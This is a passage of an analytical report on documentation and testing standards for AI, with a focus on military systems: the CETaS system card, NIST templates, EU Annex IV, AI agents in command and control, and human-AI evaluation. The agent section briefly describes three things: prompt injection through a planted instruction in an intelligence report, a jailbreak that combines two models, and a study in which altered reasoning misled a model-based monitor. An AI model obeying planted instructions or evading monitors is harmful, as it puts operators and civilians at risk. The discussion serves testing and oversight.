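Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could write the top-level claims of the safety argument. A regulator might require every maker of a pedestrian detector to show, as separate claims, how often it misses people who are partly hidden, close to the car or very young. Assessors could still disagree about whether a 22% miss rate is acceptable, but they would all have seen the number. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that a checklist would be even quicker and cheaper because it takes less reasoning to complete.

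## Documentation templates: the UK system card, the NIST draft and the EU technical file

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, the short documents that the Pentagon asks for in its test strategies, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to report results separately for different groups and conditions.

### What a model card can establish

A card for the truck recogniser might give its version number, limit its use to daylight, and report that it finds 97% of trucks on farmland and 81% in light rain. A buyer could compare these figures with those on another supplier's card and notice that neither card covers snow. But the card alone wouldn't show whether anyone had flown the drone in the rain, or how many trucks the 81% was based on.

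Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, studied this weakness for CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's research centre for technology and security. They interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They found that model cards typically don't separate claims from evidence, so a supplier can fill a field with opinion. Suppliers also tend to promote their products instead of explaining their limits. Some software completes the cards automatically, but one official worried that people would then stop asking whether a card needed anything else.

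A model card also leaves out the rest of the system. For example, the drone's software might withhold a report when the picture is too blurred. This safeguard affects how safely soldiers can use the drone, but it isn't part of the model. A system card covers the whole system, including such safeguards. Meta published one for Instagram's feed in 2022, and OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Powell and Oswald thought OpenAI's card had too little structure, and that its evidence could easily convince readers, especially non-technical ones, who would find it hard to see what was missing.

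### The CETaS system card

In January 2024, Powell and Oswald proposed a system card with fixed headings, for AI that outside suppliers help to build for UK national security bodies. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to use the drone's recogniser to find trucks in satellite pictures. Its card would have six parts:

| Part | Main contents | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | Name, version, people responsible, main findings, date of next review | Red rating for performance in haze |
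| 2. Mission and legal compliance | Users, prohibited uses, alternatives without AI, legal basis | Supplier designed the model for drones, not satellites |
| 3. Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work; origin of data, hardware and models | A subcontractor labelled the training pictures |
| 4. Performance and security | Test results, reasons for the choice of metrics, evidence of protection against attacks | Separate results for desert, forest and towns |
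| 5. Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | How analysts can report and correct a wrong result |
| 6. Future reviews | User training, monitoring, dates for updates and reviews | New review after each retraining |

The agency completes the second part alone, because it covers the agency's mission and legal powers. Suppliers would ideally help with three of the six parts. Information about the supply chain has to come from both sides. The supplier may know who labelled the pictures, and the agency can visit the supplier's offices and check whether its other customers are a security concern. The agency will usually have to run its own performance tests, since the supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use. If the supplier won't cooperate, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

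The people who review the card must be different from those who complete it. One interviewee suggested that a board of technical, legal and ethical specialists should advise a senior officer. Bailo, the software that the intelligence agency GCHQ built to manage its model cards, already requires both a technical and a policy review. But interviewees said that people with the right mix of skills were scarce, and that boards might not have time to review every system. Powell and Oswald warn that reviews can easily become a rubber stamp, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

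They also considered how strictly to define the evidence for each field. A fixed set of tests would make suppliers easier to compare and let experts concentrate on making those few tests reliable. However, it might not suit every system, and it would favour qualities that are easy to score over ones such as fairness. Alternatively, each team could choose from a large collection of methods. An agency could then accept good evidence that a supplier already had, but two suppliers might submit results that nobody could compare.

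Powell and Oswald recommend a compromise: national security bodies would approve a small set of methods and explain when to use each one. They left this guidance for future work, so the template doesn't define adequate evidence. A supplier could fill in the security field with either a certificate or a report from specialists who had tried to deceive the model. The card also has no pass marks. Powell and Oswald say that each organisation must set its own limits, for instance whether to reject a supplier that won't reveal where its training data came from.

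A more basic problem is that the card has no general place for an argument. Powell and Oswald call the completed card an assurance case, but their template has only two columns, "Instructions" and "Evidence". In the ethics part, users have to explain how the evidence supports the goal. In the performance part, they have to give reasons for choosing each metric, which is useful but doesn't explain why the result is good enough for the mission. The template therefore has part of the fault that Powell and Oswald found in model cards, because a supplier has to put claims and evidence in the same column.

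The report is stronger on contracts. Powell and Oswald suggest clauses that would let the customer carry out audits and spot checks, trace the training data, and require the supplier to report and fix faults. If the supplier wants to protect trade secrets, a trusted third party could hold the material for inspection. They also recommend keeping a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred, because investigators might otherwise have to study a retrained model that no longer makes the mistake.

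The UK government lists the template among its examples of AI assurance techniques. According to that entry, The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the method needs specialists from several fields and depends on suppliers who may not want to share everything. Powell and Oswald illustrated it with three hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real ones. A useful trial would give reviewers some system cards with important evidence missing and check whether they notice.

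### Cards in the AI Practitioner's Handbook

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026) also has a template for model cards. According to Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, teams keep these cards up to date so that auditors can check the record and other teams can reuse the model.

The handbook also includes data cards and system cards. A system card is supposed to be a "single source of truth" about a system's risks and surroundings, so the drone's supplier would need to provide evidence about the camera and the operator's screen as well as the recogniser. Whittaker says the handbook also contains checklists and a process map, which sets out recommended activities, evidence requirements and the people to consult when a problem arises.

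The handbook's templates fill some of the gap that JSP 936 leaves by giving project teams a common set of headings. But the handbook is guidance, and its legal and ethical material was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote. Whittaker's summary includes no minimum results or sample sizes, so a supplier should agree these with the project team before testing, even if it uses every template.

### NIST's outline for a testing standard

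NIST's 2025 outline for a TEVV standard is more general. It has five clauses and two appendices:

- The first three clauses cover the scope, references to other standards and definitions.
- The fourth explains how the main concepts differ, what each kind of evaluation requires and where it stops being reliable.
- The fifth covers how an organisation sets objectives, chooses methods, pays for the work and responds to the results.
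- The first appendix would contain worked examples.
- The second would list current methods, with their strengths and weaknesses.

NIST puts the specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are still immature. It considers testing well established for some areas, such as models that learn from labelled examples, but says methods for AI as a whole are changing too fast to standardise. Keeping the methods in an appendix is a reasonable way to stop a standard from becoming obsolete, but it also means two drone teams could follow the main clauses and still use completely different tests.

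In the fifth clause, NIST wants organisations to work out what they need to know before choosing a test. Otherwise, an organisation that wants to know whether its system is secure might measure only the model's security. The results could be accurate and still miss a weakness in the network that carries the drone's pictures. NIST also wants organisations to accept that some objectives may never be fully testable.

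NIST's notes on documentation come closest to requiring the explanation that the CETaS card lacks. Readers should learn what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they apply elsewhere and how they may change over time. The evaluators should also explain their choices, such as why they prioritised one objective over another. For the drone, the team would state that it never tested in snow and explain why it used its limited flying time to test in fog instead.

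Once NIST has turned the outline into a full draft, the text will go to a US committee that may propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, where other countries can change it. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

In August 2026, NIST released another draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), with comments open until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments instead of relying on one test for everyone. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* covers a more specialised NIST draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. The TEVV-Athlon framework should help a team design tests that suit its own drone, but custom tests make it harder to compare drones.

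### NIST's templates for datasets and models

A companion draft on documentation is further along. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST asked reviewers how to fit descriptions of TEVV into the templates. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and provides one template for datasets and one for models.

The basic model template has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identity is required. Governance is recommended and the other six are optional, so a card that identified the model but left out every test result would still conform.

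Amironesei and Dunietz also provide more detailed versions, called default profiles. In the default model profile, they recommend documenting evaluation, including the methods, test data and results. Separate results for different conditions, estimates of uncertainty and a log of changes are optional.

Suppose two suppliers both report that their recogniser finds 97% of trucks. The first recogniser found 32 of 33, and the second found 3,200 of 3,300. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to over 99% for the first, but only from about 96.3% to 97.5% for the second. Both suppliers could leave out these intervals and still conform to the default profile. A buyer might then choose the first recogniser because it was cheaper, without realising how uncertain its detection rate was.

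The dataset profile is stricter in one respect. If a dataset has a defined use, its documentation must include evidence of the data's quality and suitability, including whether the data are adequately distributed. A company that publishes a dataset of truck pictures for training recognisers would therefore have to explain how it checked the pictures, whereas one that publishes a finished recogniser is only advised to explain how it checked the model.

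The templates are so flexible partly because they are meant for every kind of AI. The completed documents are also public, and detailed test results can help attackers as well as users. An army, for example, wouldn't want to publish which camouflage hides a truck from its drone. Long documents also take more work to maintain and are harder for non-experts to understand.

Organisations that need more than the basic template can write their own profile, which can add fields and make optional ones compulsory but can't remove a requirement. A defence ministry could therefore require confidence intervals, results for each kind of weather and a complete change log, while keeping the main headings that civilian suppliers use. Anyone who claims to conform must state whether they mean the basic template or a particular profile, and buyers should check which.

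The templates also make information easier to find. If a card includes test results, they must appear in the evaluation field, or that field must refer to them, so a supplier couldn't report poor test results in fog only in a paragraph about the model's history.

Neither template covers a whole system. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz left system documentation for later because they consider the practice less mature and found no principled way to decide which surrounding parts to include. The safeguard against blurred pictures would therefore fall outside the drone's model card, although the CETaS card and the handbook's system card both have room for it.

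### Annex IV of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, unlike the British and American templates. Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, it must prepare a technical file with at least the applicable information listed in Annex IV, and it must keep the file up to date.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the army's drone needs no such file. But suppose the supplier adapts the recogniser for a road tunnel, where it spots broken-down trucks on camera and closes the lane. This would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the management of road traffic. The file would need the following:

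| Heading in Annex IV | Contents for the tunnel system |
|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, version, hardware and instructions for the control room |
| 2. Parts and development | Design choices, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity, tests and planned changes |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Expected accuracy, known limits and foreseeable harm, such as closing the wrong lane |
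| 4. Performance metrics | Why the chosen measures suit the task |
| 5. Risk management | How the company finds and reduces risks |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes during the system's life |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | Copy of the company's formal statement that it meets the rules |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Plan for checking performance in real tunnels |

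Annex IV is more specific about test records than the other two formats. It requires the company to include its test logs and reports, and the people responsible must date and sign the reports. The company must also describe the changes it has planned, a requirement similar to the change control plan for medical devices in the United States.

Annex IV is less exact about the strength of the results. The company must describe the "main characteristics" of its test data, but the annex doesn't specifically require a sample size for each condition or a confidence interval. A company could report that its system found every broken-down truck in 40 tests. By the zero-failure formula, that result rules out only a miss rate above about 7% at 95% confidence. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the company has to judge whether 40 tests are enough.

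For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including the tunnel system, the company also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Authorities can demand the file later, but no outside body has to read it before the system goes on sale. A signed test report gives investigators someone to question after an accident, but it does less to prevent one if only the company's employees have read it.

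Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, can supply the same elements on a simplified form that the Act requires the European Commission to produce. Outside assessors whose approval is needed must accept this form. It should reduce the paperwork for a ten-person company, but the company would still need test results to complete it.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as the tunnel system, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The delay gives companies more time to prepare, but regulators will also wait longer to learn whether completed files are any good.

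The delay is partly due to missing standards. In 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness, data quality and risk management. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025, prEN 18286 became the first draft to reach public comment. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work, so it won't determine how many trucks the tunnel company has to test. CEN and CENELEC were then aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

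A standard has legal weight under the Act only once the EU's Official Journal lists it as harmonised. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A company that has applied none must describe its own solutions in detail, and these may differ widely between companies. A company preparing a file in December 2026 therefore needs to check the Official Journal for each of the ten subjects.

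Military buyers in Europe have to find guidance elsewhere. The European Defence Agency, which supports cooperation between EU armed forces, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. The paper advises on developing and assessing military AI, but it doesn't bind national armies, and a supplier would still have to agree with each customer what evidence to provide.

### Which fields the formats share

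The drone's supplier could complete all three formats and leave the most important doubt unresolved. Its recogniser might have found all 299 trucks in a test only because they had the same paint. The supplier would report the result, describe the test data and name the version tested, but none of the formats has a field that requires it to list this doubt and explain why the result should still hold for trucks with other paint. An honest supplier that knew about the paint might mention it under the limits of the model or its data, but one that hadn't noticed would get no specific prompt to look for it.

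In the NIST column of the table below, "required" means that a document must contain the information to conform to the default profiles, which are voluntary and still in draft.

| Field | CETaS system card | NIST default profiles | EU Annex IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the system or model | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Intended use | Yes, with prohibited uses | Recommended | Yes |
| Origin of training data | Yes | Recommended | Yes, where relevant |
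| Test results | Yes, with reasons for the metrics | Recommended | Yes, with signed and dated reports |
| Monitoring in use | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
| Separate results by group or condition | Yes, with reasons for the grouping | Optional | For groups of people |
| Whole system and its users | Yes | Outside the scope | Yes |
| Change history | Updates to the card, but no separate log | Optional log | Yes |
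| Uncertainty | Likelihood of errors, where relevant | Optional | No specific field |
| Test coverage | No specific field | Only whether a dataset's distribution is adequate | Main characteristics of the test data |
| Argument linking results to use | Only for ethics | No specific field | Only why the metrics are suitable |
| Doubts and how the team resolved them | No specific field | Known limits only | Known limits and foreseeable risks only |
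| Minimum acceptable result | None | None | None |

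## AI agents in military command and control

The documentation templates rely on the supplier being able to identify the system it tested. Identifying the drone's recogniser is simple because it stays the same until somebody retrains it. It is harder to identify an AI agent, a language model that chooses its own steps towards a goal, uses other programs and keeps notes for later. Those notes can change how the agent behaves even when its version number stays the same.

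Armed forces are adopting AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces during an operation. The Pentagon's test manual for AI excludes generative models, so testers have to adapt methods designed for other systems. To examine how well those methods would work for agents, Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices that hold less well for agents.

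### Language models in US operations

Public accounts of these systems give much more detail about their speed and scale than about their accuracy. The US air campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In May, the Pentagon's chief AI officer told Congress that the Maven targeting system and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The statement doesn't name a language model in Maven, but press reports do. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the command also used Claude for intelligence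 assessments and simulated battles.

Stanley told Congress that the question was now "not whether it works" but how to expand it. However, the number of targets struck measures only output. To judge accuracy, an assessor would need to know how many suggested targets were wrong and how many of those mistakes officers caught. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) also notes that Claude is one part of a much larger system, so the total is weak evidence of the model's own performance. The pace also doesn't show how long officers spent on each target, because that depends on how many were checking. One officer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 20 officers on duty at all times would have almost half an hour.

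On the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish that Maven or a language model contributed. To find out, investigators would need a record of what the software suggested, which sources it used and what the officers changed.

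The Pentagon is also building systems in which agents do more of the work. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a June press release from the Department of War, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. The department promises "rigorous testing" and says commanders will make every decision. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents.

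### Three levels of a planning assistant

Richard and colleagues argue that test results support a claim about the fielded system only as far as the tested system, the test conditions, and the chosen test points and measures each match real use.

Suppose a staff officer asks a planning assistant for three ways to get fuel to a forward battalion by dawn. The assistant looks up fuel stocks, the weather and intelligence reports, including the drone's truck sightings. One agent plans the routes, another assigns the vehicles, and a third combines their work into three options. The officer chooses one and issues the order. The assumptions behind ordinary tests could fail at each of three levels:

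| Level | What ordinary tests rely on | How this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the language model alone | Answers to selected questions indicate how it will answer others | It fails on a kind of question that nobody tried, and its developers can't rule this out by inspecting it |
| Agent: the model with its tools, memory and control software | Testers know its inputs and possible actions, and each run tests the same thing | It chooses its own sources, combines tools in new ways and uses notes from earlier nights |
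| Deployed system: the agents, the officers and their organisation | Parts that work alone also work together, and a person can catch mistakes | The routes cross a light bridge, the vehicles are too heavy for it, and the officer has two minutes to notice |

In the bridge example, both agents may have done their own jobs correctly. The fault appears only in the combined plan, so tests of each agent alone would miss it. Before the army had the assistant, the transport and route planners might have found the problem when they talked to each other, but with the assistant that conversation no longer happens.

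Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models, used separately, each complied with a malicious user's requests less than 3% of the time. When the user combined the models, 43% of the attempts produced unsafe output. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a command system, so its figures don't predict how often a planning assistant would fail. It does show that separate safety results for two models can't simply be carried over to a system that uses both.

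### Why the same test may not recur

An officer can type the same request that the testers used and still give the model a different input, because the model also receives the latest reports, the results from its tools and its own old notes. An enemy could plant an instruction in a report, such as "ignore the northern road", and the model might obey it instead of treating it as information. Checking that the report is in the right format wouldn't catch this.

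Small differences also build up over a long task. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, and each step has a 98% chance of matching the test run if all the earlier ones did. The whole run will match only about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Many of the other runs may be just as good, because a convoy can often take more than one safe road. Testers therefore have to judge each plan on its merits instead of comparing it with a single correct answer.

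Whether to keep the assistant's notes between runs is a harder choice. If the testers erase them, the runs are closer to independent and the zero-failure formula may apply, but every run then tests the assistant as it would be on its first night. If they keep the notes, the test is more realistic, but a false note from one run could affect all the later ones. A sensible programme would do both, using several sets of notes from long exercises as starting points.

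Some evidence would still carry over. For a hypothetical trial of the fuel assistant, it might divide as follows:

| Evidence from the trial | After two weeks of new notes | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks every order that an officer hasn't approved | Still valid | Still valid, if the new model has no other way to send orders |
| The route calculator gives correct distances | Still valid | Still valid |
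| 300 planning runs that started without notes | Describe only a fresh start | Useful mainly for comparison with new runs |
| Officers caught 24 of 30 planted errors | Weaker, because they may have become less alert | Weaker, because the new model may make different mistakes |
| A set of test tasks with agreed answers | Reusable | Reusable, unless the supplier has trained the model on them |

### Models from outside firms

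The army probably won't train the assistant's language model itself. It will buy access to a general-purpose model, whose supplier may publish scores on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge but make no claim about what they mean for fuel convoys. Critics can also misuse benchmarks. Kane and Chaudhry warn about military reliance on language models by citing a 2025 benchmark in which the models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and looking up fuel stocks in a database is a different task from answering those questions.

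The army can't inspect most of a model's training data. It may therefore be unable to tell whether the model solved a planning exercise or had been trained on the exercise and its answer. New exercises that the supplier has never had access to would solve this, but the army would have to keep writing them.

techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the trade association, argues that a buyer who can't test a model independently has to rely on the vendor. It cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. The company said current systems weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the US government disagreed, and they had no shared basis for settling the question. Test results alone might not have settled it, since the two sides could also have disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

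Model updates are a further difficulty. A supplier may change a model on its own servers when it chooses, though a copy on the military's servers can stay fixed. Governments also push for updates. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's January strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, and in May it increased the number of suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight. They say its capacity for evaluation has not grown to match. If a proper trial with officers takes six weeks, a unit with a 30-day deadline has to shorten the trial or finish it after people start to rely on the model.

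The UK is moving in a similar direction. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract on 2 December to let the armed forces swap models without replacing the underlying systems. This would make it easier to drop a bad supplier, but also to change the most important part of a system after it has been tested. Each swap should therefore require a fixed set of repeat tests, much as a change control plan requires for changes to a medical device.

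### The AI Model Arena

The UK has also started to compare suppliers' models itself. In November 2025, the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements such as those in JSP 936. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. Advai (2025), the company that developed it with the ministry, says every model takes identical tests and the results appear on a leaderboard.

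Suppliers are easier to compare on identical tests than on documents they write themselves. The ministry presents the Arena as a first selection before more comprehensive tests ahead of deployment, but also says it will ultimately give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques". The first description is easier to defend, because a ranking of models can't show what a planning assistant will do after a month of notes, or whether a tired officer will notice its mistakes.

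The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a notice from September 2026, is an example of how the Arena works. Suppliers compete to provide object detection for a swarm of land-attack or reconnaissance drones, or for other roles in the "land domain". This task is much closer to the truck recogniser than to a planning assistant. Stage 1 was due to score the suppliers' models by 11 October. In Stage 2, until 30 October, the remaining suppliers were to work with military users and more representative data. Stage 3 is due in early 2027.

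The later stages matter because the top score in a large competition is partly luck. If 100 recognisers each find 90% of trucks in the long run and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will typically score about 95% on a test of 200 pictures. The ministry should therefore test the winner again on new pictures before treating its score as evidence of performance.

### Narrower claims, with an expiry date

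Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support a broad claim such as "the planning assistant is reliable". They recommend several narrower claims, which for the fuel assistant could include:

- It has a limited role, such as planning deliveries for one brigade from a list of approved sources.
- Testers can recognise a bad plan from the steps behind it, including when the final answer looks acceptable. A convoy might arrive on time in a test even though the assistant used last week's bridge report.
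- Ordinary software blocks forbidden actions before they happen.
- Testers know how much its plans normally vary, because they have repeated the same task with the same model, tools and starting notes.
- When someone corrects a false note, the correction reaches every copy of it and every plan that used it.
- Testers have planted errors in the messages between agents and measured how far they spread.

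Some of this evidence can be gathered only once the assistant is in service. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the approved assistant and regularly give it the same requests as the working one. If their plans start to differ by more than the normal variation, the team investigates. The copy is frozen because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline may adjust to a slow decline and never raise an alarm. Approval would also expire on a set date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

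The list is a good starting point for a contract, but much of it is untested. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents work and didn't run a command agent in an operational trial. They found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts, and classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Many of the proposed methods come from recent preprints and have weaknesses. For example, a second language model could check thousands of planning records, but in one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised such a model's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

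A limited role is also harder to define in war than a driverless car's ODD is on a road, because an enemy may deliberately create situations that the assistant's testers left out. If the army sets the limits narrowly enough to test everything inside them, the assistant may be of little use when the bridge is destroyed. Richard and colleagues also don't specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests, so two units with the same assistant could reach opposite decisions about retesting from the same monitoring data.

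The most important gap is in testing human supervision. Richard and colleagues identify supervision as one of the weakened assumptions but don't assess how to test it, because that requires experiments with people. Yet the Pentagon relies on supervision when it promises that commanders will make every decision.

### The officer as part of the system

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people who use a system are part of it, so testers should measure what people and AI achieve together. In its example, an algorithm that is right 95% of the time may do worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time if people find its mistakes harder to fix.

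A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let a be the share of the assistant's plans that are good, s the share of good plans that officers wrongly reject or spoil, and c the share of bad plans that they catch and correct. The share of good final plans is then

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Testing AI models without the officers who use them can lead to choosing the wrong assistant. Suppose officers spoil 2% of the good plans from either of two assistants. The first produces good plans 95% of the time but doesn't show its sources, so officers correct only 20% of its bad plans. After their review, 94.1% of the plans are good, slightly fewer than if they had never intervened. The second produces good plans 90% of the time but shows its sources, so officers correct 80% of its bad plans, and 96.2% of the final plans are good.

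Four measures would give a risk owner a better picture:

| Measure | How to test it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decision quality | Experts score final plans without knowing who or what drafted them | Experts may disagree about what makes a good plan |
| Workload | Officers report how hard they worked; eye tracking shows where they looked | A low workload may mean that they stopped checking |
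| Over-reliance | Count how many planted bad plans they approve, and how many good plans they reject | Planted mistakes may be easier to notice than real ones |
| Time to detect errors | Time how long they take to object, and compare this with the time before the convoy leaves | An average leaves out officers who never noticed |

The test should also include officers working without the assistant and the assistant working without officers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), which isn't specifically about the military, proposes asking whether a human-AI team can do something that neither could do alone, or do it much better than either could alone. If officers plan equally well without the assistant, the army might still want it to save time, but should know that this is the only benefit.

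The Department of Defense already advises developmental testers to examine whether people's trust in a system matches its performance. It is difficult to get enough people for this, and Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to have tens of test participants at best, whereas an algorithm can run thousands of cases. If 30 officers each see one planted error and 24 catch it, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. Showing each officer 20 errors would produce more data, but they would soon learn to expect mistakes and check more carefully than they would in service. Helmer and colleagues add that nobody can yet simulate human behaviour in a validated way, so simulated officers can't make up for the shortage of participants.

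Neither Helmer et al. nor Richard et al. report a trial of officers working with a command agent, so the case for these measures rests on reasoning and older research into automation. Richard et al. review that research, which found that more automation usually improves routine performance but makes people slower to recover when the automation fails. Helmer et al. think the basic purpose of testing has not changed, since operators surprised designers long before AI.

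Once the assistant is in service, an army can collect further evidence by recording which plans officers reject and why. The approval rate alone would be hard to interpret, because it rises both when the assistant improves and when officers stop reading its plans.

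## How the cases compare, and why many rules set no format

A fixed form and an independent judge are separate safeguards, and a regime can have one without the other:

| Regime | Who requires evidence | Is the form fixed? | Who judges it | Judge's independence | Updates | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK defence | Ministry of Defence, through JSP 936 | No; its templates are guidance | Risk owner | Usually low, though military aviation has its own regulator | Team tests old and new behaviour | Part 1 of the policy, with no rule on which test results |
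| US defence | Department of Defense manuals | For the plan, but not for the AI results | Milestone decision authority | Part of the department; a separate test office checks some programs | Team revises the plan after major changes | The manuals; the test office has removed its reports |
| Civil aviation | EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration | Lists of records, with an open layout; AI rules unfinished | The regulator | High | Retraining on the ground, then a documented change | Rules and guidance, but generally not test records |
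| US medical devices | FDA | Yes, for most new devices | FDA reviewers | High | New submission, or a change plan that FDA has already approved | A summary, often without basic facts |
| US driverless cars | UL 4600, a voluntary standard | Topics only | Mostly the company | Low | Company decides when to release new software | Crash reports, but not every company's mileage |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Countries that apply it | A safety case, with details unsettled | Approval authority | High | Monitoring and reporting in service | Only the rules so far |
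| EU AI Act (high-risk duties start in December 2027) | EU law | Yes, by headings | Usually the company | Low | Company keeps the file current | Not the technical file, though authorities can demand it |

None of these regimes sets a general pass mark for an AI model's accuracy. The army's drone team has unusual freedom because it has no compulsory form to complete and usually doesn't have to convince an outside assessor.

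### Goal-setting rules and Piper Alpha

Much British safety law deliberately leaves the method open. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates the UK's nuclear sites, distinguishes two kinds of law in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). Prescriptive law sets out what people must do, whereas goal-setting law sets out what they must achieve and lets them decide how. A prescriptive rule for the drone might require 299 clean passes in each kind of weather. A goal-setting rule might require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" and leave the team to show that it is.

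Britain's offshore oil industry has tried both detailed rules and goal-setting (Paterson, 2011, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). After the drilling rig Sea Gem sank in 1965, killing 13 people, Parliament passed a law in 1971 that allowed detailed safety regulations. Officials took until 1980 to finish all eleven sets. The rules on controlling wells came last, several years after some of the largest platforms had started production. In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens concluded that workplaces on land had too many detailed rules, which gave people the impression that safety was the government's job. Parliament adopted goal-setting for those workplaces in 1974, but the offshore industry kept its detailed regulations.

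On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that the system for authorising maintenance had failed, so workers used equipment before its repair was complete. He thought prescriptive rules encouraged companies to focus on compliance and were poorly suited to dangers that arise when several components interact. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

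The resulting 1992 regulations let operators choose their methods but listed what every safety case had to demonstrate, including that the operator had identified all major accident hazards. From the end of November 1995, it was also unlawful to run an installation unless the regulator, HSE, had accepted its safety case, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). This form of goal-setting was much stricter than JSP 936, under which the risk owner can accept a dozen slides.

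The approach spread to Australia, which dropped its prescriptive offshore rules after Piper Alpha and largely adopted safety cases, according to the chemical engineers' institution IChemE. Hopkins writes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that a US presidential commission recommended a similar approach after the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

HSE's 1995 evaluation found broad support among managers and "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk", but that evidence came from risk calculations in a limited number of safety cases, which the operators had prepared themselves. Only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Compliance cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and many managers found the process too bureaucratic.

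Acceptance also didn't guarantee that a platform continued to match its safety case. When HSE later inspected about 100 installations, it found that the quality of maintenance management varied widely, even between platforms with the same operator. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* argues that the system amounts to management discretion, with overworked officials examining confidential documents. Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms* accuses the industry of using the language of "modern goal-setting" to resist any specific target.

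### How the UK nuclear regulator applies goal-setting to AI

In the seven months to March 2026, ONR worked through possible uses of AI with nuclear companies and other regulators. In one use, a model would examine X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would check every weld that the model classed as seriously defective, but only a sample of those it cleared.

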